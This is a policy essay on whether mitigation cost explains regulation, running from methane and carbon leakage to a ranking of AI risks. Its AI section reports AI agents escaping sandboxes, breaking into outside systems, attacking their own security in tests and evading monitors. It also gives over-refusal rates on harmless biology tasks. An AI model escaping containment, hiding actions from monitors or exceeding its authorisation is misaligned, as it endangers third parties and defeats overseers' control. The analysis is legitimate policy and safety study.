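ExxonMobil, Shell and BP, three of the largest producers, publicly backed federal methane limits before the 2020 repeal. They had commercial reasons, since they sell gas as a cleaner fuel than coal and leaks undermine that claim. Their productive wells also spread the cost of new equipment over more output.

Small producers have a stronger case against the rules. The average marginal gas well yields about 22,000 cubic feet a day, worth about $24,000 a year at $3 per thousand cubic feet, so the $3,000 valves in the example would cost an eighth of its annual revenue. Producers also argue that such wells are too small to be super-emitters. The figures support this, since even the largest marginal gas wells produce only about 70 kilograms of methane an hour, below the threshold of 100. But that argument applies to the reporting programme. Small wells should still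 be checked for leaks, because together they may emit millions of tonnes of methane.

Trade associations represent both groups, and the associations' public and private positions have differed. Santarsiero describes an investigation by Fieldnotes, a group that monitors the oil industry, which drew on hundreds of pages of internal trade association documents. Fieldnotes concludes that the industry voiced support for federal rules while working covertly to "eviscerate" them. It also counts at least three dozen meetings on methane rules between the EPA and industry representatives in the first year of the second Trump administration. Fieldnotes is a critic of the industry, and a company can sincerely favour federal rules while opposing costly details. But the API campaigned to abolish the methane charge altogether.

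Supporters of methane rules had no lobby comparable in size to the industry's. Valve repairs create some work for leak-detection firms, but the company that saves the gas also resists the rule. The "green spiral" therefore has little business support to build on, however cheap the repair.

### Rules that lasted, and duties on importers

In 1971, long before it had a climate policy, Norway banned flaring except in emergencies, and in 2015 it began to tax vented and flared gas. It now emits less methane per unit of oil and gas than any other country. The IEA estimates that if every producer matched Norway, global oil and gas methane would fall by more than 90 percent. Norway's fields are offshore and run by relatively few companies, so officials can police them far more easily than hundreds of thousands of small American wells.

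Canada is a closer comparison, since its gas is also cheap. It tightened its federal rules in December 2025, aiming to cut oil and gas methane by 72 percent from 2012 levels by 2030, though the result will depend on how strict the provinces are. Colorado, which in 2014 became the first US state to limit methane directly, recently finalised controls on existing operations, and federal changes do not displace them. Companies there sell into the same gas market as those in other states, so the price of gas cannot explain why Colorado's rules held.

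The EU's methane regulation began to take effect in 2025. It requires operators in the EU to find and repair leaks and to measure their emissions. Since May 2025, importers of oil, gas and coal have had to report where the fuel came from and how its producers control methane. From 2030, imported fuel must meet a limit on methane emitted per unit of energy. That date still stood when the IEA published its survey in spring 2026, so in late 2026 importers must report this information but do not yet have to meet the limit.

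Much will depend on what proof the EU accepts from importers. If an importer could buy fuel from a leaky producer and a certificate from a clean one, emissions might not fall. EU energy ministers have endorsed certification and a method that traces fuel back to the field that produced it. Even with tracing, exporters could send their cleanest gas to Europe and the rest elsewhere. The IEA estimates that if the EU, the UK, Japan, Korea and China all required producers to cut emissions to the lowest achievable level, and producers complied, global methane emissions would fall by more than 12 million tonnes a year. The EU imports most of its oil and gas, so much of the burden falls on foreign producers, which probably made the regulation easier to pass.

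### What a low price leaves unsolved

Regulators cannot charge for methane that nobody has measured. Estimates of emissions from abandoned oil and gas wells range from 0.4 million tonnes a year, in a study the IEA cites, to the IEA's own figure of around 3 million. Satellites find the biggest leaks more reliably, but companies and governments responded to only about 12 percent of the notices that a United Nations alert system sent them in 2025. The response rate was nearly a third in countries with a designated contact and 2 percent in countries without one. The IEA calculates that prompt repairs would have avoided about 6 million tonnes of methane.

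The EPA wants to drop its own reporting programme partly because of "insufficient evidence of the nature and duration" of these leaks. Satellites give only snapshots, and their estimates depend on uncertain wind speeds. But the programme required operators to investigate, which is how anyone would find out how long a leak had lasted.

Operators also bear little of the damage. A leak of 100 kilograms an hour loses gas worth about $375 a day at $3 per MMBtu. It warms the climate as much as 72 tonnes of CO2 a day, which would cost about €5,800 in EU allowances. An abandoned well may have no owner left to pay for plugging it, and plugging yields no gas to sell. The United States has almost 4 million abandoned wells. Strict liability can also discourage companies from looking for leaks, because any leak they detect puts them in violation of the law. The proposed 24-hour repair period is a reasonable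 answer to that problem, unlike the plan to end outside reports.

Party control explains the timing of American policy better than cost does. Each reversal since 2016 followed a change of party in the White House, and none followed a jump in the price of repairs. The low cost may have helped the rules survive in part, since the EPA is only loosening them. Another possible reason is that when Congress cancelled the 2020 repeal, it barred the agency from issuing substantially the same one without new legislation. Because cutting methane costs only about $12 a tonne, cheap remedies should have produced the most durable restrictions in this sector, but they have not done so in the United States.

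## Trade exposure and other rival explanations

The American methane rules show that cost can't be the only thing that decides how strictly a government regulates a sector. For steel and cement, the main rival explanation is foreign competition. If European mills pay for their emissions and Turkish mills do not, customers can buy from Turkey, and Europe loses jobs while the emissions continue elsewhere. On this view, governments have been lenient with steel because foreign mills could take its market, regardless of what clean steel costs.

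The substitute-cost and trade-exposure explanations overlap. A plant that can run cleanly for €10 a tonne has little extra cost to pass on, so its foreign competitors gain little from the rule. Foreign competition therefore matters mainly where the substitute is expensive. Sectors with expensive substitutes and no foreign competitors can separate the two explanations. The cost explanation predicts that governments will spare these sectors, while the trade explanation predicts that they will restrict them.

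### When imports can undercut a local plant

If a local and a foreign plant have the same production costs, the foreign plant can undercut the local one when:

carbon cost per tonne of product > extra freight per tonne + border charge per tonne

Making a tonne of cement releases about 0.6 tonnes of CO2. Suppose foreign cement costs €30 a tonne more to deliver than local cement. A carbon price of €5 adds €3 to the cost of a tonne of local cement, so customers keep buying it. A price of €80 adds €48, so they switch to imports unless there is a border charge. Making a tonne of steel releases about 2 tonnes of CO2, so the same carbon prices add €10 and €160, and few foreign mills have freight costs high enough to offset the €160. Power companies rarely lose customers this way, because nearly all the plants that can supply those customers pay the same carbon price.

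Economists measure carbon leakage as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. If a rule cuts European emissions by 100 tonnes and adds 14 tonnes elsewhere, the leakage rate is 14 percent. Leakage can happen quickly, when a company runs its European plants less, or slowly, when it builds its next plant on another continent. BusinessEurope (2025), a business lobby, surveyed 120 companies and found that most expected rising carbon prices to hurt their investment in Europe. But 91 of the 120 came from industries that receive free allowances to prevent leakage, so they had a reason to overstate the harm.

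For the years from 2013, the EU judged the risk to a sector by its carbon intensity and trade intensity. Carbon intensity was the cost of the sector's allowances, including their effect on its power bill, divided by its value added. Trade intensity was its exports plus imports, divided by its turnover plus imports. A sector qualified for full free allocation if its carbon intensity exceeded 5 percent and its trade intensity exceeded 10 percent, or if either exceeded 30 percent. Cement qualified on carbon intensity alone. Many other sectors had a carbon intensity below 5 percent and qualified on trade intensity alone. Sectors that did not qualify produced only about 15 percent of manufacturing emissions in the trading system. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Commission can still assess either a whole industry or a single product. Makers of a single product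 therefore have a reason to argue their own case.

### What the studies of leakage found

*Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2014) uses 2009 telephone interviews with managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six countries. Interviewers asked whether carbon pricing would force the firms to move production or close. The answers were scored from 1 (no effect) to 5 (closure), with 3 meaning that at least a tenth of production or jobs would go. Firms in the emissions trading system averaged 2.1 and other firms 1.5. Glass, steel and cement makers were among the most vulnerable, but the average firm did not expect to close in any industry.

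The interviewers then asked how the answer would change if the firm received free allowances for 80 percent of its emissions. Most managers said it would not change. Martin and colleagues used the answers to estimate each firm's probability of relocation, then calculated where free allowances would reduce the risk most. The EU's rules gave these firms free allowances for 52 percent of their emissions. With better targeting, 13 percent would have kept the leakage risk the same, and less than 2 percent would have kept the risk to jobs the same. Sampling error could raise those figures to about 22 and 7 percent. An earlier version of *Industry compensation under relocation risk* estimated the overpayment at about €6.7 billion a year.

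These results depend on what managers said they would do, and on treating a score of 3 as a 10 percent chance of leaving and a score of 5 as 99 percent. A government would also struggle to find the firms that need help, because every firm has a reason to say it needs help. The risk was real, since even the best distribution of allowances left about 13 percent of emissions at risk. Foreign competition can explain some of the free allowances, but not why so many firms get them.

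Most studies of firms' actual behavior in the early years of the EU ETS found no carbon leakage. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence that the system had increased net imports, measured either by value or by the carbon released in making the goods.

*Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) tracked the emissions of 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, including 261 that owned plants in the EU's emissions trading system. If regulated companies had moved production abroad, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen relative to other companies, but the difference was close to zero. Regulated companies cut their European emissions without significantly raising their emissions elsewhere, and the data rule out leakage rates above about 14 percent.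 But the study covers only moves within a company, so it would miss a European cement maker losing customers to a Turkish one, which is probably the likelier route for leakage in cement and steel.

Newer evidence does point to a shift in trade. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms' Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, compared French manufacturers' imports of products that the EU's carbon rules cover with their imports of other products. By 2019 the average firm's share of regulated imports that came from outside the EU had risen from 29.7 to 34 percent because of the trading system. The effect became statistically significant only from 2013, which the researchers attribute to tighter rules. Allowance prices that year don't easily explain the timing, since they were only about €4, but firms may have been acting on the prices they expected. A glut of one regulated product,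 such as Chinese steel, could also have raised the share, and a comparison with unregulated products would not remove its effect.

### Why little leakage in the past proves little

The studies that found no leakage covered years when carbon was cheap. During the period that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied, the allowance price fell from €24 to €4, which in the example above adds €2.40 to a tonne of cement, far less than the freight on imports. Their model also allows for leakage that begins only at high prices. A moderate price can lead a multinational to develop cleaner methods and use them everywhere, reducing its emissions abroad too. A higher price can shrink its European business so much that developing those methods is no longer profitable.

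Free allowances also gave the companies that looked most vulnerable in the data a financial reason to stay in the EU. A firm that closed a plant lost that plant's free allowances. Closing a clinker plant that received 700,000 a year meant giving up €3.5 million a year when allowances cost €5 each, and would mean giving up €56 million at €80.

Free allowances did not protect against every kind of leakage. Under the rules from 2013, a plant kept its full allocation until its output had fallen by half. A cement maker could have made 40 percent less clinker, imported the difference and sold the spare allowances. At €5 an allowance, it would have earned about €4 for each tonne it did not make, hardly enough to cover shipping. At €80, it would have earned €64. Low prices therefore better explain why plants did not make partial cuts, and free allowances better explain why they did not close.

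Cuts in free allocation help show what happens without that protection. Marchioro found that after the EU introduced its benchmarks, the plants that closed or left the trading system were those whose emissions were furthest from the cleanest producers'. Some of their customers may have gone to cleaner European plants, as the policy intended, and some to foreign ones. Willemaers, in *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions*, compares plants that lost many free allowances in the sudden drop in 2021 with plants that lost few. A plant's emissions can fall because it runs more cleanly or because it makes less, and only the second could be leakage.

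The border charge should eventually be a better test, since it changes a sector's exposure to foreign competition without making its clean product any cheaper. In a simulation by Coster and colleagues, a carbon price of €100 alone cut the emissions from making French firms' inputs by 0.4 percent. Adding an equal charge on imports cut them by 3.1 percent and reversed the leakage. The price of manufactured goods rose by 1.4 percent, compared with 0.9 percent under the carbon price alone. The simulation covers only the inputs French firms buy, so it can't show what would happen to global emissions or to exports. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026), still sees a risk of leakage in exports.

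The first trade figures cannot yet confirm this. The EU imported 6.71 million tonnes of finished steel in the first quarter of 2026, about 1.05 million tonnes (13.55 percent) less than a year earlier, according to *EU finished steel imports fall 3.22% in March* (2026) from the steel statistics service ISSB. But ISSB's *EU finished steel imports from third countries jump 60.78% in December* (2026) reports that buyers had been restocking before the charge began, and December's imports were about 0.98 million tonnes higher than a year earlier. Stockpiling alone could account for nearly the whole fall. However, analysts at S&P Global saw no strong sign of early buying in seaborne trade. Tighter trade measures also discouraged imports, and importers will not start buying certificates until February 2027.

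### Comparing cases that differ in one respect

Comparing power with heavy industry cannot settle whether restrictions follow cheap substitutes, because the two sectors differ in too many other ways. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reports that EU industrial emissions fell by less than 9 percent between 2013 and 2022, while emissions from the more strictly regulated energy sector fell by nearly 30 percent. Energy companies had cheaper substitutes, but they also had no foreign competitors and few free allowances.

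Cement and steel are a better pair, because both have expensive substitutes but cement is much less exposed to trade. Argus Media's *CBAM 'successfully' in force since start of year* (2026) reports that importers declared 1.66 million tonnes of goods in the first six days of the border charge, of which 98 percent was iron and steel and 0.5 percent was cement. Six days is a tiny sample, but the split fits cement's low value for its weight. If trade exposure alone decided how strict the rules were, the EU would treat cement more strictly than steel, but it gives both the same protection from leakage and the same schedule for losing free allowances. The trade explanation could still hold if cement stays local only while the carbon price is low, and the freight example shows that this is reasonable, at least for plants near a port.

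Comparing cement and glass supports the trade explanation. Both need very hot furnaces and qualified for free allowances, and neither can switch cheaply to a clean process. The border charge covers cement but not glass. Under current law, cement makers will lose their free allowances by 2034, while glassmakers have no such schedule. Clean cement has not become cheaper since legislators agreed to this phase-out, so protection from imports must explain much of the difference.

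Heating and trucking cannot move abroad, so a government that worried only about leakage would restrict both. In 2023 the EU created a second trading system for heating and road fuel, in which suppliers would have to buy every allowance from 2027. Governments and the European Parliament agreed in late 2025 to delay this until 2028. The law also releases extra allowances if the price passes about €45 a tonne in 2020 prices. Leakage can't explain this caution, but the cost of replacing boilers or the fear of raising household bills might.

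Trucking is evidence against the idea that restrictions follow cheap substitutes. In 2024 the EU required manufacturers to cut the average emissions of new trucks by 45 percent by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040, although electric trucks were not yet a cheap replacement on long routes. But manufacturers can meet the first target largely with trucks for shorter routes, so they will not face the full cost of replacing long-haul trucks until later.

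Canada ended its fuel charge in April 2025 but kept its carbon price for large factories. The trade explanation predicts the reverse, because factories compete with American ones and commuters do not. Drivers saw the fuel charge at the pump, whereas factories pay only for emissions above a benchmark, which keeps their average carbon price low and hides it from voters.

Farming in Denmark and New Zealand shows that trade exposure need not prevent a government from planning a charge on farm emissions. Both countries export much of what their farms produce, and neither protects farmers with a carbon charge on imported food. Denmark has agreed to tax livestock emissions, while New Zealand has abandoned its planned charge. The comparison is imperfect because the countries differ in the treatments available to farmers and in how much their economies depend on farming.

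### Lobbies, visible prices, foreign consent and party control

Restrictions may also fail where a few large producers each have a lot to lose. Steel and cement fit this explanation, but European power companies were also large and well organised, and they lost their free allowances in 2013. New Zealand's farmers defeated a price on their emissions even though they were many separate producers. Membership of a strong association seems to matter more than the number of firms. Restrictions can also increase concentration. Marchioro found that in industries that lost more free allowances, emissions later became concentrated among fewer companies.

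Voters' dislike of visible prices can explain the delay to the heating charge and the end of Canada's fuel charge. It also fits the EU's aviation mandate, which added about 80 cents to a typical ticket in its first year. It explains less about steel and cement, because buyers of cars and houses would barely notice the cost of clean materials.

The need for foreign consent explains why the EU could charge for flights inside Europe and for ships calling at its ports, while its charge on long-haul flights and the IMO's global price ran into opposition. Party control explains changes over time, such as the swings in American methane policy, better than it explains differences between sectors.

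### When the restriction makes the substitute cheap

The causation could also run the other way, with restrictions making clean technology cheap. In that case, regulated firms should find cuts they had not made before. Mirova, an investment firm, summarises research by Colmer and colleagues in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* It reports that French manufacturers in the trading system cut their emissions by 14 percent in its first phase and 16 percent in its second, compared with similar unregulated firms. The researchers detected no fall in jobs or output. According to *Mind the Emission Gap*, the effect of stricter policy holds even where there are technological barriers.

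Cuts of that size, though, are closer to the partial measures that even hard-to-abate sectors can afford than to a clean substitute for a blast furnace or a cement kiln. Still, they suggest that cost estimates made before a rule are too high for the first fifth or so of a sector's emissions.

Reverse causation also explains little about electricity, the case that best fits the cost account. Britain had cheap gas before it had serious climate policy, and solar power fell in price mostly because of subsidies, since EU allowances were too cheap for most of the 2010s to have contributed much.

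Lenient restrictions are a bigger problem for the test than strict ones, because two decades of free allowances may have kept clean steel and cement expensive. Comparing cement with glass could help to settle this. If the cost of clean cement falls faster than that of clean glass after cement loses its free allowances, the restriction probably contributed, although any extra subsidies for cement would make the comparison less clear.

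### Seven sectors side by side

The table scores the seven sectors as they stood in late 2026. The restriction score is, as before, the higher of the scores for the required cut and the average price. The other columns run from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Substitute cost means the cost of removing most of the sector's emissions, with cutoffs at about €50 and €150 per tonne of CO2 equivalent. The scores for trade exposure and opposition are judgements.

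| Sector and place | Substitute cost | Trade exposure | Organised opposition | Restriction in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, EU | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Oil and gas methane, US | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cement, EU | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Steel, EU | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Aviation, EU | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Shipping, EU | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Livestock, Denmark | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

A few scores are close calls. Livestock gets a 3 for cost because no available treatment removes most of the methane. American methane gets a 2 for restriction because the 2024 rule is still law, although the government has delayed parts of it and wants to loosen it. Aviation's 2 is generous and depends on the carbon price for flights within Europe. Shipping is near the line between 2 and 3. The EU charges for all the emissions from voyages between its ports but only half the emissions from voyages to or from other regions.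 If each kind of voyage produced half the emissions, an allowance price of €80 would mean an average price of €60 a tonne.

If the cost of substitutes determines how strictly a sector is regulated, restrictions should weaken as that cost rises. Electricity fits, but aviation and shipping have the most expensive substitutes and stricter rules than steel and cement. If trade exposure determines it, electricity and cement should face the strictest rules and steel and livestock the weakest, and only cement is clearly out of place. Organised opposition fits about as well, but observers notice a lobby most easily when it has won, so its scores depend on the outcome more than those for the other explanations do. Reverse causation, in which restrictions make substitutes cheaper, predicts the same pattern as substitute cost. The two explanations differ only in whether the restrictions or the cheap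 substitutes came first, so they can't be separated using a table for a single year.

Restriction's rank correlation is about −0.4 with substitute cost, −0.6 with trade exposure and −0.7 with opposition. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and values closer to −1 mean that restriction falls more consistently as the other score rises. With seven cases, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.79 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so none of these is.

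Small changes in the scores shift the correlations by more than the explanations differ from one another. If cement's trade exposure were 2 instead of 1, because imports would rise at a high carbon price, the correlation for trade would be about −0.9. If the table used American power plants, whose average carbon price was about €2 in 2023, the correlation would be zero for cost and −0.2 for trade. Adding countries would help more than adding sectors, because power companies in China, the United States and the EU can all buy cheap solar panels but pay very different carbon prices.

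## Sorting AI risks by the cost of reducing them

The climate cases alone are not enough to establish whether cost decides what governments restrict, but AI provides new cases. As with the sectors, it makes sense to sort AI risks by how much they cost to reduce before looking at any laws.

The mitigation cost of an AI risk is what a developer or user gives up to reduce it. It has four parts:

- extra computing, the processing power that a safeguard uses
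- lost usefulness, the legitimate work that the system refuses, interrupts or does worse
- delay, the time that testing and repairs add before a release
- ground lost to competitors, the customers and investment that move to a less careful rival

AI risk has no unit like the tonne of CO2, since nobody can count the attacks a filter prevented. We can therefore compare the costs of safeguards, but not their cost per unit of harm avoided.

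With most AI safeguards, a developer keeps the same model and adds a filter, a monitor or a human check, much as a gas company keeps its well and replaces a leaking valve. Solar power could undercut coal because it replaced coal, but a filtered model will still cost slightly more to run than an unfiltered one, even if the filter becomes almost free. Falling costs alone therefore won't persuade every developer to use one. Some safeguards do pay for themselves, as some valve repairs do. For example, a business will pay more for an AI agent that doesn't delete the wrong files. But developers earn little by protecting people from fake sexual images or engineered diseases, because the victims are rarely their customers.

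The table sorts five risks from cheapest to most expensive to reduce.

| Risk | Main remedy | Main cost | Evidence for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images made without consent | Refusing to make them | A little lost usefulness | Reasoning about lost uses |
| Help with biological weapons | Filters and refusals | About 1% more computing, some refusals of harmless biology | Developers' figures and an outside test |
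| Help with cyberattacks | Refusals and restricted access | Lost usefulness for defenders, delay | OpenAI's statements and press reports |
| Errors and bias in high-stakes decisions | Testing and human review | Staff time | Hypothetical examples |
| Systems acting outside their authorisation | Monitoring, isolation, pauses | About 20% more computing on monitored work, weeks of delay | OpenAI's figures and press reports |

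### Sexual images and biological weapons

A company can block its image generator from undressing people in uploaded photos, and almost nobody loses a legitimate use. A broader filter may also block medical drawings or art. Neither filter affects people who run a downloadable model on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Preventing that misuse would require measures aimed at whoever publishes the model or hosts the images.

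Help with biological weapons is harder to block cheaply because the same knowledge serves medicine. Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models using classifiers, programs trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percent. The new version adds about 1 percent to computing costs and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless queries.

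*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced the compute its classifiers use. It first replaced separate checks on questions and answers with one classifier that reads both, which caught more attacks but used 50 percent more compute. It then put a smaller classifier in front, so that only about a tenth of conversations reached the larger one. Together with other improvements, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. Adding probes, which are simple calculations on numbers the model produces while writing its answer, brought the total reduction to more than a factor of 40. The published figures roughly agree, since 23.7 percent plus half is about 36 percent, and a fortieth of that is 0.9 percent.

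An average refusal rate over all conversations doesn't show whose requests are refused. Suppose one harmless conversation in a thousand concerns advanced biology, and all the wrongful refusals occur in those conversations. A wrongful refusal rate of 0.05 percent would then mean refusing half of the biologists' harmless requests.

*BioFirewall* (2026), an outside test, also found that some models often refuse harmless biology tasks. When asked to screen biological sequences for danger, Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of 100 harmless sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 18, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Screening sequences is a safety task, so the refusals hindered defensive work. These rates come from a specialised test and don't apply to ordinary use.

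Wrongful refusals can rise from one model version to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how three models handled harmless biology prompts. GPT-5.5 refused too much on 8.3 percent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 1.1 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, the newest, on 2.2 percent. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, unsafe answers to the most dangerous prompts fell from 5.7 to 0.2 percent. OpenAI accepted slightly more wrongful refusals in exchange for far fewer dangerous answers, and most people would probably do the same.

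### Cyberattacks: withholding the dangerous part

In cybersecurity, harmful and useful requests often look the same, because defenders also have to find flaws and check whether attackers could use them. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

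OpenAI therefore withheld some of Astra's capabilities from its public release in September 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version can review and patch code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing proof-of-concept exploits (programs that demonstrate how to attack a flaw). A small group of testers would get the advanced functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

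These limits make Astra less useful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. They may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that don't appear directly related to security. In the company's tests, Astra with Daybreak access completed 100 percent of tasks such as finding and patching flaws, while the ordinary version completed fewer.

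The restrictions also apply to a product OpenAI wants to sell. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sees selling models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release frustrated users and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also slowed Astra's development in August and paused internal work that fell short of its stricter security rules.

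### Errors and bias: paying people to check

Companies and governments can use AI to sort job applicants, assess loans or support medical decisions. A filter cannot remove the AI's mistakes, because a wrong decision can look just like a right one. The usual remedy is to have a person check the results. If reading an application takes ten minutes, checking the AI's assessment takes five, and staff cost €30 an hour, then reading costs €5 and checking costs €2.50. The check uses up half of what the AI would have saved, a much larger share than a 1 percent filter takes.

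Better engineering can't remove every trade-off in reducing bias either. Suppose a lender uses AI to flag applicants who are likely to default, in two groups of 1,000 people each. The first group has 100 people who would default, and the second has 300. In each group the tool catches 60 percent of the future defaulters, and 60 percent of the people it flags would default. It therefore wrongly flags 40 of the 900 reliable payers in the first group (4 percent) and 120 of the 700 in the second (17 percent). Unless the tool becomes perfect, the lender can equalise those rates only by letting the groups differ in the share of defaulters caught or the share of flags that are correct.

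Measuring the errors is difficult too. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, after finding it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly.

### Systems that exceed their authorisation

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

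One remedy is to train models to respect limits. OpenAI built a simulated version of the July test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added that observing no failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

Another remedy is to monitor what the models do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the work it covers, though the overhead varies widely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring.

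This is close to what Anthropic's first misuse classifiers cost, but a similar fall to 1 percent seems unlikely without a new idea. Anthropic achieved much of its saving by starting with cheap detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more expensive investigators, and OpenAI's monitor already uses that design. Monitoring an agent also requires examining long sequences of actions.

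A cheaper monitor might still miss things. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

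### Why stopping costs the most

After the July incident, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After the September incident, it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

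A pause stops the safe uses of a model along with the dangerous ones. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a month from its models and spends $40 million a month on the computing to run them. A filter that adds 1 percent to the computing bill costs $0.4 million a month, and monitoring that adds 20 percent costs $8 million. Delaying a new model that would have raised revenue by half costs the developer $50 million in sales each month. If 5 percent of existing customers also leave for a rival and stay away for a year, the developer loses another $60 million over that year.

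A company that stops would lose less ground to its rivals if they stopped too, but it cannot arrange that alone. Constantin reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down, although by the end of the month the company said it had paused some of its higher-risk training.

The length of a pause depends on whether engineers can find a fix. In September, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, so that pause was short. GPT-6.1 Astra could stay shelved much longer, because training a model to stay within its authorisation is less predictable than patching software.

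### How uncertain the ranking is

Companies supply most of the cost figures, and they have a reason to report low costs if they are selling a safe product and high costs if they oppose a rule. The methods also differ. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the computing costs of the first classifiers from 1,000 sampled exchanges with Claude, while OpenAI's 20 percent is a rough figure for very different work.

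The middle of the ranking could easily change. Checking a few AI decisions a day may cost a hospital less than losing Astra's advanced functions costs a security company. A model's abilities also matter. OpenAI began withholding Astra's functions because the model had become so capable.

Engineers can estimate the cost of capturing carbon at a cement plant because they know how to build the equipment. Nobody can yet make a highly capable agent reliably stay within its authorisation, so we can't estimate the cost of doing that, and the 20 percent is the cost of a partial measure. Removing most of the risk could cost much more, and the only complete remedy available now is to stop using or training such systems.

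### Building cheap safeguards first

Some AI safety researchers argue that engineers can do more to advance regulation by building safeguards than by lobbying. Regulators cannot enforce a limit on something they cannot measure, and a precaution rarely becomes standard while it is expensive and hard to reproduce. Evaluating an AI agent thoroughly can take months of skilled work, so cheaper tests would make a legal requirement easier to accept. Tools that let auditors examine a model without copying it would also weaken the objection that inspections expose trade secrets.

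Anthropic's classifiers offer some support for this view. Cunningham and colleagues say that computing costs and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the first system, and they then greatly reduced both. But Anthropic was deciding what to add to its own product, so the case is better evidence about developers than about legislatures.

The comparison with solar power is also limited, because solar panels spread partly by saving buyers money, while most AI safeguards still add a small cost that a careless competitor can avoid. Advocates of building safeguards first also point to cameras and satellites that made methane leaks visible, and the EU did adopt methane rules for imported fuel. But in the United States, methane rules have not stayed in place even though leaks are cheap to repair.

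Waiting for cheap safeguards can also delay them, because AI developers, like polluting firms, have less reason to look for a remedy when no rule requires one. Governments could instead fund the research or require better safeguards by a set date, as the EU did with clean aviation fuel. A deadline might speed up work on cheaper monitoring, but it can't guarantee a solution to unauthorised action, so the law would also have to specify whether developers must stop if no solution is found.

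## Which AI risks the law restricts, and whether cost explains it

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It gave companies about four months to stop their systems from making sexual images of real people without consent. Companies that sell AI for sorting job applicants or deciding who gets public services received another 16 months to meet rules on errors and bias. The first safeguard is cheap and the second is expensive, so cost would predict this difference. Cost explains much less of what governments have done about biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI agents that exceed their authorisation.

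Some AI laws make a company publish its safety plan, report incidents or submit to an audit, but let it release whatever it builds. Others limit what it may build or release. Only these limits count as restrictions here. The scoring rule for climate laws likewise gives no points for a duty to report emissions.

### A ban where safeguards are cheap

The ban on sexual images has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers systems that companies design to make them. It also covers general image generators if abusive images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. These safeguards can include training a model to refuse, filtering requests and checking finished images. To be adequate, they have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them unlikely enough.

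Under this wording, the ban becomes stricter as engineering improves. If the best filters miss 5 in 100 abusive requests today and 1 in 100 next year, a company whose filter still misses 5 would probably fall short of the standard, even though legislators had changed nothing. The EU's benchmarks for free carbon allowances tighten similarly because they follow the cleanest plants.

Providers lose few legitimate customers, because the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and leaves out images made with consent, many medical uses and cartoons. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they stop "nudification" apps from spreading through their services. Apps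 hosted outside the EU will be harder to police.

### The same duties for cheap and expensive risks

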